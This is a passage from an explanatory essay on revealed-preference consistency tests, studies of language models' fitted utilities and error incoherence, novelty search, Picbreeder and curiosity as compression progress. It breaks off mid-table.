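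Two budgets make a weak test. If the composer divided her $100 at random, with every split equally likely, she would contradict herself only if she spent less than a third on hours in January and less than a third on tickets in February. The chance of both is one in nine, so someone choosing at random would pass eight times out of nine. Experimenters therefore use many more budgets.

### How consistent people are

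*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this kind on Dutch households. A 2011 blog post about the experiment, *Who is rational?*, gives the number of households as 1,182. According to the paper, each person made 25 choices, dividing tokens between a blue account and a red one, and chance then determined which account paid out. A computer drew a new budget at random for each round. For example, one round might let someone put 80 tokens in blue, 40 in red, or any mixture that gave up two blue tokens for each red one.

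Consistency varied a great deal within and between social groups. In an earlier version of the study, Choi and colleagues reported that consistency was higher among people with high incomes, people with more education, and men. In the published version, a rise of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The experiment did not assign consistency at random, so this doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthier. People who are careful with tokens in an experiment may also be careful with their savings.

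Exact consistency is rare when the test is demanding. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP across all 50 choices. No utility function that rises with every good fits all the choices of the other 134, but their mistakes were mostly modest. The average index over all 154 was 0.870, so for a typical subject the contradictions vanish if we ignore rejected baskets that would have saved less than about 13% of the budget. Aguiar and Kashaev cite evidence that the index is very sensitive to the design of the test, so it would be unwise to compare this figure with scores from other experiments.

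### The Allais choices

Someone could pass every budget test and still not maximise *expected* utility. GARP concerns whether choices fit any utility function, while expected utility also requires the independence axiom. Many people violate this axiom in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

Imagine an urn with 100 numbered balls. You draw one, and your prize depends on its number:

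| Gamble | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain to make them millionaires. Many of the same people choose D over C because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

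A and B differ only if you draw one of the first eleven balls, as do C and D. On those eleven balls, C is identical to A and D is identical to B. Under independence, the last 89 balls should make no difference, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. In terms of expected utility, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing), while preferring D to C means that it is smaller, so no assignment of utilities to the three prizes can produce both preferences.

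Savage, whose own theory includes a version of independence, made the Allais choices when he first saw the gambles. He then set them out in a table much like this one and decided that he had made a mistake. Others have defended the choices by arguing that getting nothing from B might hurt more than getting nothing from D, since choosing B meant giving up a certain million. If "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", the two choices no longer conflict. This defence is reasonable, but it brings back the triviality problem unless there is some limit on which feelings count as part of an outcome.

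### What language models prefer

Economists have also given these tests to language models. Andrews reports that in 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's index, better than people did in comparable experiments. But the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and the model is now several generations old.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a much broader claim in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and one about AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each language model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and let it answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of what it stands for.

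The answers to a repeated question can differ, so the researchers fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted some of the answers and then checked how well they predicted the rest.

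Larger models were more decisive, and a utility function fitted their choices better. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) was below 1%, compared with 25% for an agent choosing at random within each pair. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, also came closer to the average of the utilities of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

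Like other forced choices, these questions can hide gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat always answering "A", whichever option is listed first, as a sign of indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities more accurate. But this example can't distinguish indifference from a gap. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, a few extra dollars should be enough to make it choose the money, but the next amount in the example is $10,000.

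A model's choices might also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. These tests did not vary the model's role, however, which seems to matter more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist, for example, made it considerably less likely to satisfy GARP.

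In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. An invented example would run from a medicine that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. A model that prefers the middle version to some other outcome should also prefer the better versions to that outcome. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers a better version to the middle one, the middle one to the other outcome, and the other outcome to the better version. The team checked the ladders, kept 100, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes.

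This is how often GPT-5.4 models became no less likely to choose the ladder's outcome at every step up:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, but a model with settled preferences should still do better than this. The largest of the three models was not the most consistent, which casts doubt on the claim that coherence simply grows with size. All three did better when they were allowed to reason before answering.

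Results for moral choices were similarly mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of moral dilemmas each, and 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its twelve. The result could depend on how serious the dilemmas were and on the order of the options.

Consistent preferences may still have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the original method with seven recent models and found equally consistent preferences, with the fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund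 an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

Judges who did not know which piece was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since judges preferred the pieces they wrote when urged to try hard 76.8% of the time. They also did worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. So the prize could affect the writing, but the models' own rankings did not. Those rankings may still influence other behaviour, as Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which models' preferences were reflected in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do.

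On this evidence, language models choose approximately as if they were maximising utility when they answer one kind of question in one kind of setting. The evidence that they have a single set of preferences across settings is much weaker.

### When models go wrong

An agent pursuing the wrong goal should keep making the same sort of mistake. An agent with no steady goal should make different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study the errors of language models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

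error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Their errors are the same size, but only the first is consistent. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.)

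They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, its answers varied more, though they were about as accurate on average.

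This is compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps. Hägele and colleagues found that allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. When a model reasons for unusually long without being instructed to, that may be a sign that it is not making progress.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at difficult tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit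 of a wrong goal.

That conclusion needs some care, because error-incoherence is the proportion of error due to variance, and it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4, its total error falls from 32 to 5 while its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A system can also have a goal and still give scattered answers. A student who wants only a high mark will still guess on the questions she can't do, and guess differently on another day.

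The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that capable models automatically become steady optimisers, but they cannot show that a model trained towards a bad objective would pursue it erratically.

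### Orderly choices without calculation

An agent can pass consistency tests without calculating any utilities. Suppose the composer spends half her money on studio hours and half on tickets every month. She will never break GARP, because her purchases are the same as those of someone who maximises the number of hours multiplied by the number of tickets. She only has to divide her money by two, without comparing any baskets.

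*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes a 1962 model by the economist Gary Becker in which each consumer picks at random, with equal probability, from the baskets that use up her budget. If a thousand composers with $100 each did this, they would spend an average of about $50 each on studio hours. Together they would buy about 5,000 hours at $10 an hour and about 2,500 at $20. Demand falls when the price rises, as in textbook theory, though no composer has weighed up her options. Peck (2006) shows that average purchases in this model are identical to those of a utility maximiser, who in this case spends half her budget on each good. The group's average purchases therefore look perfectly consistent, even though about one composer in nine contradicts herself at the January and February prices.

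Demand is orderly because of the budget. When studio hours cost more, baskets with many hours become unaffordable, so even a random choice contains fewer hours on average. Becker also considered consumers who act from inertia and try to do what they did before (Peck 2004). They too can produce a falling demand curve, because a price rise forces some of them to change. The economist Israel Kirzner objected that somebody has to set the prices, and that a market can reach equilibrium only if at least some people act with a purpose. Econlib notes that this objection may not trouble economists who study choices outside markets. Even within markets, the objection does not justify inferring from orderly demand that buyers calculate.

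Individual consistency is harder to produce by chance than an orderly average, because someone who chooses at random across 50 budgets will almost certainly contradict herself. But the composer would get a perfect score by following her half-and-half rule. A language model could likewise rank outcomes consistently by repeating rankings common in human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason.

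To find a calculating maximiser, researchers have to look at how an agent reaches its choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity while it read a description of an outcome. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, so these models do seem to contain information about their ranking of outcomes. But a model may contain that information without using it to calculate what to choose.

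## Why ignoring the objective can help a search

The argument for play relies on the claim that a measure of success chosen in advance is a poor guide when searching for anything really new. The best-known evidence comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). In some of its computer experiments, a search solved the problem far more often when it was not rewarded for getting closer to the solution.

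### A score that points the wrong way

The simplest way to search is hill-climbing, which makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and stops when no small change helps. Suppose the composer wants a bell sound from a synthesiser with one dial, and she scores each setting out of 100 for how well it suits her piece.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
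| Sound | drone | drone | drone | drone | buzz | click | hiss | bell | bell | bell |
| Score | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

She starts at 5. Setting 4 is better and setting 6 is worse, so she moves to 4, then to 3, then to 2. Both neighbours of 2 score lower, so she stops there with a drone worth 40. To reach the best bell, she would have to pass through a click and a hiss, both worse than the buzz she started with. Her score is a deceptive objective, because improving it at each step leads her away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them further in.

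With one dial this hardly matters. She would reach the best bell sound from four of the ten starting settings, so she could start again a few times or listen to all ten. But thirty such dials have 10^30 combinations, and she may reach the best sound from only a tiny fraction of them.

She gives the best sound the highest score. A calculating maximiser who knew all her scores would turn straight to 10, and one who suspected that something good lay beyond the hiss would put up with a few bad sounds to reach it. Deceptive objectives are therefore a problem for agents that search by small improvements, as agents with limited time often must, but they don't show that wanting the best sound is a mistake.

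Researchers already dealt with such traps by accepting an occasional change for the worse, keeping the candidates varied, or setting a series of easier goals. Lehman and Stanley object that the first two methods still rely on the score for direction, and that nobody can design a good series of goals without roughly knowing the route. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its slope helps a search reach it.

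### Rewarding what is new

The alternative is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2008) first presented in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It works like this:

1. Describe the behaviour of each candidate in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could give the place where it stops.
2. Compare this description with those of the other current candidates, and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. Find the k closest and take the average distance to them.
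3. Let the candidates with the highest averages reproduce, with small random changes.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its average is above a set threshold.
5. Check whether any candidate has solved the problem, and if not, repeat.

The average in step 2 is the candidate's novelty:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ_{i=1}^{k} dist(x, μ_i)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ_i is the i-th closest behaviour to it, and dist is the distance between the two. Suppose the composer has tried settings 2, 3, 4 and 5, describes each sound by its setting, and sets k to 2. Setting 6 is 1 away from 5 and 2 away from 4, so its novelty is 1.5. If she went back to 3, the closest settings would be 3 itself and one of its neighbours, at distances of 0 and 1, so the novelty would be 0.5. She therefore prefers the click at 6 to the drone at 3, even though the click scores 5 and the drone scores 30. If she keeps choosing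 this way, she will get past the hiss to the bells.

Novelty search is more useful when a huge number of candidates behave in relatively few ways. An unlimited number of programs could steer a robot, for example, but they can leave it in only a limited number of places. On a dial with ten settings, by contrast, novelty search is no quicker than trying them all. Lehman and Stanley also began with very simple programs and let them grow, so simple behaviours tended to appear before complicated ones. With a two-legged robot, the search first finds different ways of falling over. Once it has run out of those, it can find something new only if the robot stays on its feet for a while.

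### Mazes and what followed

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes whose dead ends came close to the goal. Small neural networks steered the robots. In some runs, the networks that reproduced were those whose robots stopped closest to the goal in a straight line. In others, they were those whose robots stopped in the most unusual places, and in a third set the choice was random. This is how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

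| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many attempts as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing at random. But novelty search also failed when the researchers removed two of the outer walls. The robots could then wander into open space, where they could be rewarded for stopping in new places without any skill at getting through a maze.

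Lehman and Stanley had picked mazes that would mislead a search that rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better measure, since a robot that kept reducing it would reach the goal. But measuring that distance requires already knowing the way through the maze, and nobody knows the steps to solving an ambitious problem in advance.

Their other experiment is better evidence that the effect is general, because it used a standard problem with a standard measure. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, while those from a search that rewarded distance covered 2.88. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the other search covered 6.8.

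Other researchers soon repeated the maze result with a different evolutionary method. Searching for novelty alone was quickest, but combining novelty with closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions. Most later work followed this direction, aiming for both variety and quality.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not tend to improve what it finds. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, uses the score again but does not discard every result that scores badly. The researcher divides the possible results into kinds, and the program saves one result of each. It picks a saved result at random, changes it slightly and checks what kind the new result is. If it has nothing of that kind yet, it saves the new result. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two scores higher.

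The composer could use this method with her five kinds of sound. She starts with the buzz at 5. One notch to the left she finds a drone, and she replaces it with better drones until she has one that scores 40. One notch to the right of the buzz is the click. It scores only 5, but she saves it because it is the only click she has. From the click she finds the hiss, and from the hiss the first bell, which she replaces with better ones until she reaches 100. She never compares the click with the drone, so its low score doesn't stop her from using it to reach the bells.

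The result depends on how she sorts the sounds. If she had put the buzz, the click and the hiss into one category of noises, she would have discarded the click in favour of the buzz and never built on it.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, list MAP-Elites among several methods that found better and more varied solutions by letting a search switch goals. MAP-Elites still optimises an objective within each category. Its success suggests that deception comes from making all candidates compete on one score, and that a search can avoid it without giving up scores.

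### A skull that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures, partly inspired novelty search. A small neural network generated each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site then showed her a new set with random changes. She could repeat this for as long as she liked and publish the result, which other visitors could breed from. By the time the site closed, around 2016, visitors had published almost ten thousand pictures.

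One of the most famous pictures bred on the site is a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced its ancestry through 74 generations, which included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The people who chose those pictures liked them as they were and had no skull in mind. Woolley and Stanley report that trying to breed a particular image on the site, such as a flower or a butterfly, was futile, while novices without a plan often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

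They then used six of the site's pictures as targets. They ran the same software, but it now chose parents automatically by how closely they resembled the target. It never reproduced the more complex pictures, even though it had produced all six before. It did reproduce the simpler ones, but with much larger networks than the originals.

This is good evidence that resemblance is a deceptive objective, because a dish does not look much like a skull. But the experiment also removed the human judges. Someone who wanted a skull might have kept the dish for its symmetry, which an automatic comparison with the target could miss. The stories about famous pictures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because among thousands of pictures some good ones will have come about by accident, and people remember those.

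Some methods can also reach a target by aiming for it. Kumar and colleagues copied the skull exactly using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which adjusts a network's connections bit by bit to reduce its errors. However, they needed the finished skull to measure those errors, and it didn't exist until Picbreeder's visitors bred it.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reversed Woolley and Stanley's experiment by removing the people without adding a target. AI models that can interpret images chose the parents, published pictures and rated one another's work, with no instructions about what to make. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions. With the standard settings, the models' collections scored below the human collection on all four of the researchers' measures, which included how varied the pictures looked and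 how well they covered a list of 1,824 everyday things. The models kept publishing slight variations on the same few forms, such as a fox or a fishbone.

The pictures became more varied when the researchers replaced a quarter of the models' choices with random ones, and also when they gave the models a thousand different personalities. By one measure, the range of subjects was then slightly wider than in the human collection, but 10% to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that may have inflated the result. Having no objective was therefore not enough to match what people had done. Picbreeder also needed visitors who could see that a dish was worth keeping and who had different tastes.

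### Whether creativity needs no objective

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, apply these ideas to human achievement. They compare painting a masterpiece to finding it among all possible images. They say objectives can help someone improve her golf swing but are less helpful for bigger ambitions. The experiments don't support the stronger conclusion that creativity needs no objective at all.

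Novelty is itself a score, and Lehman and Stanley say their method maximises it, so novelty search still has an objective. It is arguably an unusual one, because it doesn't specify a destination and the scores change with every discovery. For example, the novelty of setting 6 drops from 1.5 to 0.5 once the composer has tried it. A single-goal maximiser could still pursue novelty all its life, with a utility function that gives higher numbers to more varied histories. Such a function would not be trivial, since it would rule out doing the same thing every day. The maze results show that one fixed objective can work much better than another, but they are not evidence against having one.

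Someone also has to choose how to describe behaviour. In the mazes, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, and the task was to stop in a particular place. When they used only the robot's distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could look alike, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Keeping useful steps distinct mattered, but the description did not have to be precise. Dividing the maze into 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions, and recording 200 positions along each robot's route made no significant difference. Lehman and Stanley advise ignoring differences in behaviour that have nothing to do with the objective, but a researcher can follow this advice only with the objective in mind.

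The maze with missing walls shows that a search rewarding only novelty can wander when there is too much space to explore. Lehman and Stanley reply that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better there, so the failure is no reason to go back to objectives. They also suggest setting a minimum standard for every candidate and rewarding novelty among those that meet it. For a maze, the standard could be that a robot must stay inside. Living things similarly all have to reproduce but can live in very different ways. Lehman and Stanley warn that their results do not prove novelty search is better in general, and recommend using it to find a rough solution, then using an objective to refine that solution.

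*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* points out that technology, mathematics and art keep producing new things, although none of these fields as a whole has a single fixed goal. The people in them, however, often pursue goals with great determination. Velcro's inventor, for example, worked towards his for about eight years. An advantage of a field having no common goal is that people with other aims can take up what he made. Picbreeder had no common goal either, though Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that some visitors had objectives of their own.

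A search with a fixed objective can also surprise the people who set the objective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) describes how evolution in computers often does literally what a researcher asked, but in a way nobody expected. Some of the results were clever solutions that the researchers had not considered or had thought impossible.

### What the route leaves behind

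Two searches can arrive at the same picture but leave very different starting points for the next search. Kumar and colleagues compared the Picbreeder network that draws the skull with a network they had trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them in different ways.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears early, and mostly the same connections draw both sides of the skull. Changing the strength of a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, separate, tangled parts of the network draw the two sides, and changing a connection distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first a unified factored representation, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the second a fractured entangled representation and compare it to a messy program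 full of copied and pasted code.

They think the difference comes from the order in which features were discovered. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favoured finding symmetry first. If this is right, it matters for creativity, because turning one face into another requires changes that leave it looking like a face.

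Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues cannot tell whether its knowledge of addition had become unified or more training had just covered up the gaps. They present all this as a hypothesis, and their detailed evidence comes from a few small pictures. Picbreeder's software also grows networks from small to large, which may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same software produced bloated networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it targets.

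Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, later tested how this difference affects learning. They retrained both kinds of network on only part of the skull, so that the mouth gradually opened and closed again, and repeated this thirty times. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while in the ordinary network it steadily decayed. When they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull instead, both networks decayed badly. The Picbreeder network therefore resisted damage only from changes that suited its organisation.

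They also trained new networks by gradient descent, adding a term to the objective that rewarded the networks for organising the picture internally as the Picbreeder network did. These networks forgot less than ordinary ones, but more than the Picbreeder network. An objective can therefore produce some of the benefits of an open-ended search, though in this case the objective had to be based on the result of such a search.

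Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, say that the work on representations was a breakthrough in their understanding of creativity. They agree with Stanley that fixed goals restrict creativity, but they now put more weight on the path someone takes to understand a subject. They compare creativity to assembling a jigsaw for which no picture exists yet but whose pieces still have to interlock, and they reject the idea that it is random.

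They conclude that creativity needs constraints, which differ from objectives. A piano with three working keys rules out most tunes but does not rank the rest. Their view therefore fits play that follows self-made rules better than it fits turning dials aimlessly.

Budd and Scarfe also discuss a 2024 definition of open-endedness from a team led by Tim Rocktäschel. On this definition, a system is open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer but become more predictable as the observer sees more of the system's history. An endless hiss meets the first condition because nobody can predict its details, but it fails the second because hearing more of it doesn't make those details easier to predict. The second condition therefore separates interesting novelty from noise without specifying what anyone should make.

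### Evolution as a creative process

Biological evolution has no goal, and Currie and Turner find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in it. It combines existing things when parents' genes mix, or when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. It explores when a population becomes better suited to its surroundings over generations. It transforms the range of possibilities when, for example, multicellular organisms appear, which can grow much larger than a single cell and give different cells different jobs.

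Currie and Turner think the usual requirement that a creative process be intentional is appealing because creativity is linked to praise. Nobody deserves praise for the horns of *Triceratops*, but the horns and the process that produced them can still have much of what people value in creative work. Currie and Turner therefore argue that we lose little by dropping the requirement, and that we can still praise people for being creative on purpose.

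Evolution has no goal, but it still involves some optimisation. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best at the moment, so a population tends to climb towards the nearest fitness peak, like a hill-climbing algorithm. The fitness landscape also changes as species alter their surroundings, as when earthworms transform the soil and make room for other organisms. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists who argue that selection can hold innovation back by removing the poor intermediate forms that lead to something better, and that much of the growth in complexity came from random change. They acknowledge that this view is controversial.

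If Currie and Turner are right, creativity in general requires neither an agent nor play, since mutation and the mixing of genes can supply the variation. Someone who thinks original thought needs play can reply that thinkers, unlike evolution, cannot wait millions of years or discard millions of failures. Even novelty search, which also gets its variation from random changes, needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the hard maze. A composer who has time to try only a few hundred sounds needs a better source of ideas than random changes. Play might be one, but so might her training, a friend's suggestion or a commission with odd requirements.

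## Curiosity treated as a reward

A composer with time to try only a few hundred sounds could choose them by working out which experiments are likely to be worth the effort. Some AI researchers think all exploration, including play, is this kind of choice or something close to it. In their view, an agent is still maximising when it experiments, because it either learns something it can use later or is rewarded for the learning itself. If they are right, even an agent that maximises a single goal can have good reason to explore.

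### What an experiment is worth

The composer's usual method yields 10 an evening. A friend describes a different one, which the composer thinks has a 0.2 chance of yielding 20 an evening and would otherwise yield 4. Its expected yield is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2, so if she had only one evening, she would stick to her usual method.

But she has 20 evenings. If one evening is enough to show how good the new method is, she can try it once and then keep whichever method is better. If the new one is good, she gets 20 × 20 = 400. If it is bad, she gets 4 on the first evening and 10 on each of the other 19, which makes 194. On average she gets 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 194 = 235.2, compared with 200 if she never tries it.

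The trial leaves her 2.8 worse off on average on the first evening, because she gives up 10 for an average of 7.2. On each later evening she is 2 better off on average, because she has a 0.2 chance of gaining 10. Two later evenings more than make up for the first, so the trial is worthwhile if she has at least three evenings in total. She should try it on the first evening, because she loses 2 on average for each evening she waits.

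Decision theorists call the gain from finding something out the value of information. If her friend could tell her beforehand whether the new method would suit her, she would average 240, so the answer would be worth 40 to her. She gets 35.2 of that by finding out for herself. The answer is worth something only because it might change what she does. If the new method could never yield more than 9, she would carry on as before whatever she learned, so the answer would be worth nothing.

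She doesn't need to like novelty to reason this way. A calculating maximiser with the same numbers would make the same choice, and AIXI explores for the same reason.

The numbers are hard to get. If the chance of 20 were only 0.02, the trial would lose 5.68 on average and gain 0.2 on each later evening, so 20 evenings would not make up the loss. The break-even chance is about 3%. A composer who has tried many new methods may know whether 2% or 20% is closer, but a beginner would be guessing, and neither can list a method that nobody has thought of. The amount of calculation also grows quickly. With ten untried methods there are 11^20, or about 7 × 10^20, ways to fill the 20 evenings, and the best choice for each evening depends on how the earlier ones went. Some problems of this kind have short cuts, as the walk across the three rivers did, but others do not.

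### A reward for learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on machines that get a reward for learning. In his short history of AI, *2006*, he wrote that no theory of AI would be convincing unless it explained curiosity and creativity, and he proposed to explain both as the behaviour of reward maximisers (Schmidhuber, 2006).

Schmidhuber points out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that an agent with unlimited computing power would not need a special reward for curiosity, because it would discover for itself whether curiosity was useful and act accordingly. A machine with limited computing power would take far too long to do this, especially when external rewards are rare, so he thinks its designers should build curiosity in. He assumes that understanding the past better can only help an agent, and he sets aside cases in which curiosity harms it.

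His agent keeps a record of everything it does and perceives, and it constantly looks for shorter ways to store that record. Whenever it finds one, it gets a reward equal to the number of bits it has saved:

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the agent's history up to the present moment, p(t) is the compression program it had a moment ago, and p(t+1) is the one it has now. C is the number of bits a program needs to store the history. The intrinsic reward, r_int, is the improvement in the agent's compression of its history. Schmidhuber allows other ways of comparing the old and new programs' bit counts, but subtraction is the most obvious. Better prediction also improves compression, because an agent that can predict the next event does not need to store it.

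Suppose an agent hears 1,000 drumbeats, each either loud or soft. Storing them one at a time takes 1,000 bits. Then it notices that the same eight beats repeat throughout. It now needs 8 bits for the pattern and perhaps 50 for the instruction to repeat it, so its reward is the number of bits saved, 1,000 − 58 = 942. If it goes on listening, it has almost nothing left to save, so the reward drops to about zero. If someone had chosen the beats by tossing a coin, the agent would almost certainly find no shorter description and get no reward. The familiar and the random are both boring because the agent cannot improve its description of either.

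Both programs have to store the same history. Otherwise the agent could seem to be getting worse merely because it had more to store. The subtraction also stops the agent from gaining reward overall by forgetting the rhythm and relearning it, since it would lose as much reward by forgetting as it gained by relearning.

Schmidhuber uses this to separate beauty from interest. He calls something beautiful to an observer if she can describe it briefly, and interesting while her description is getting shorter. A song she has just heard ten times in a row may still be beautiful, but she has nothing more to learn from it. One with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary to her. She should choose a song with a pattern that she doesn't know yet but can soon learn. The choice depends on the listener, and Schmidhuber suggests that people who have studied twelve-tone music enjoy Schönberg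 more because they can find patterns that others miss.

He applies the same idea to science, art and jokes. The law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of every falling apple. When he learned to juggle three balls, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he kept them up for longer. Much of his evidence about people is anecdotal like this, but he also cites a 2005 experiment in which a related measure explained some shifts of visual attention better than certain earlier approaches.

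### Surprise and progress

A simpler way to make an agent curious is to reward it for being surprised. Schmidhuber's first system, in 1990, got more reward the worse its predictions were. He assumed that the predictions would improve wherever they were bad. But such an agent may stay in front of a screen of random noise forever, because it will never learn to predict the next flicker. Rewarding good predictions instead would be no better, since the agent could settle in a dark room where nothing changes.

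In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement. Suppose an agent visits three rooms five times each, and these are the percentages of its predictions that turn out wrong:

| Room | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 | Total reward for error | Total reward for improvement |
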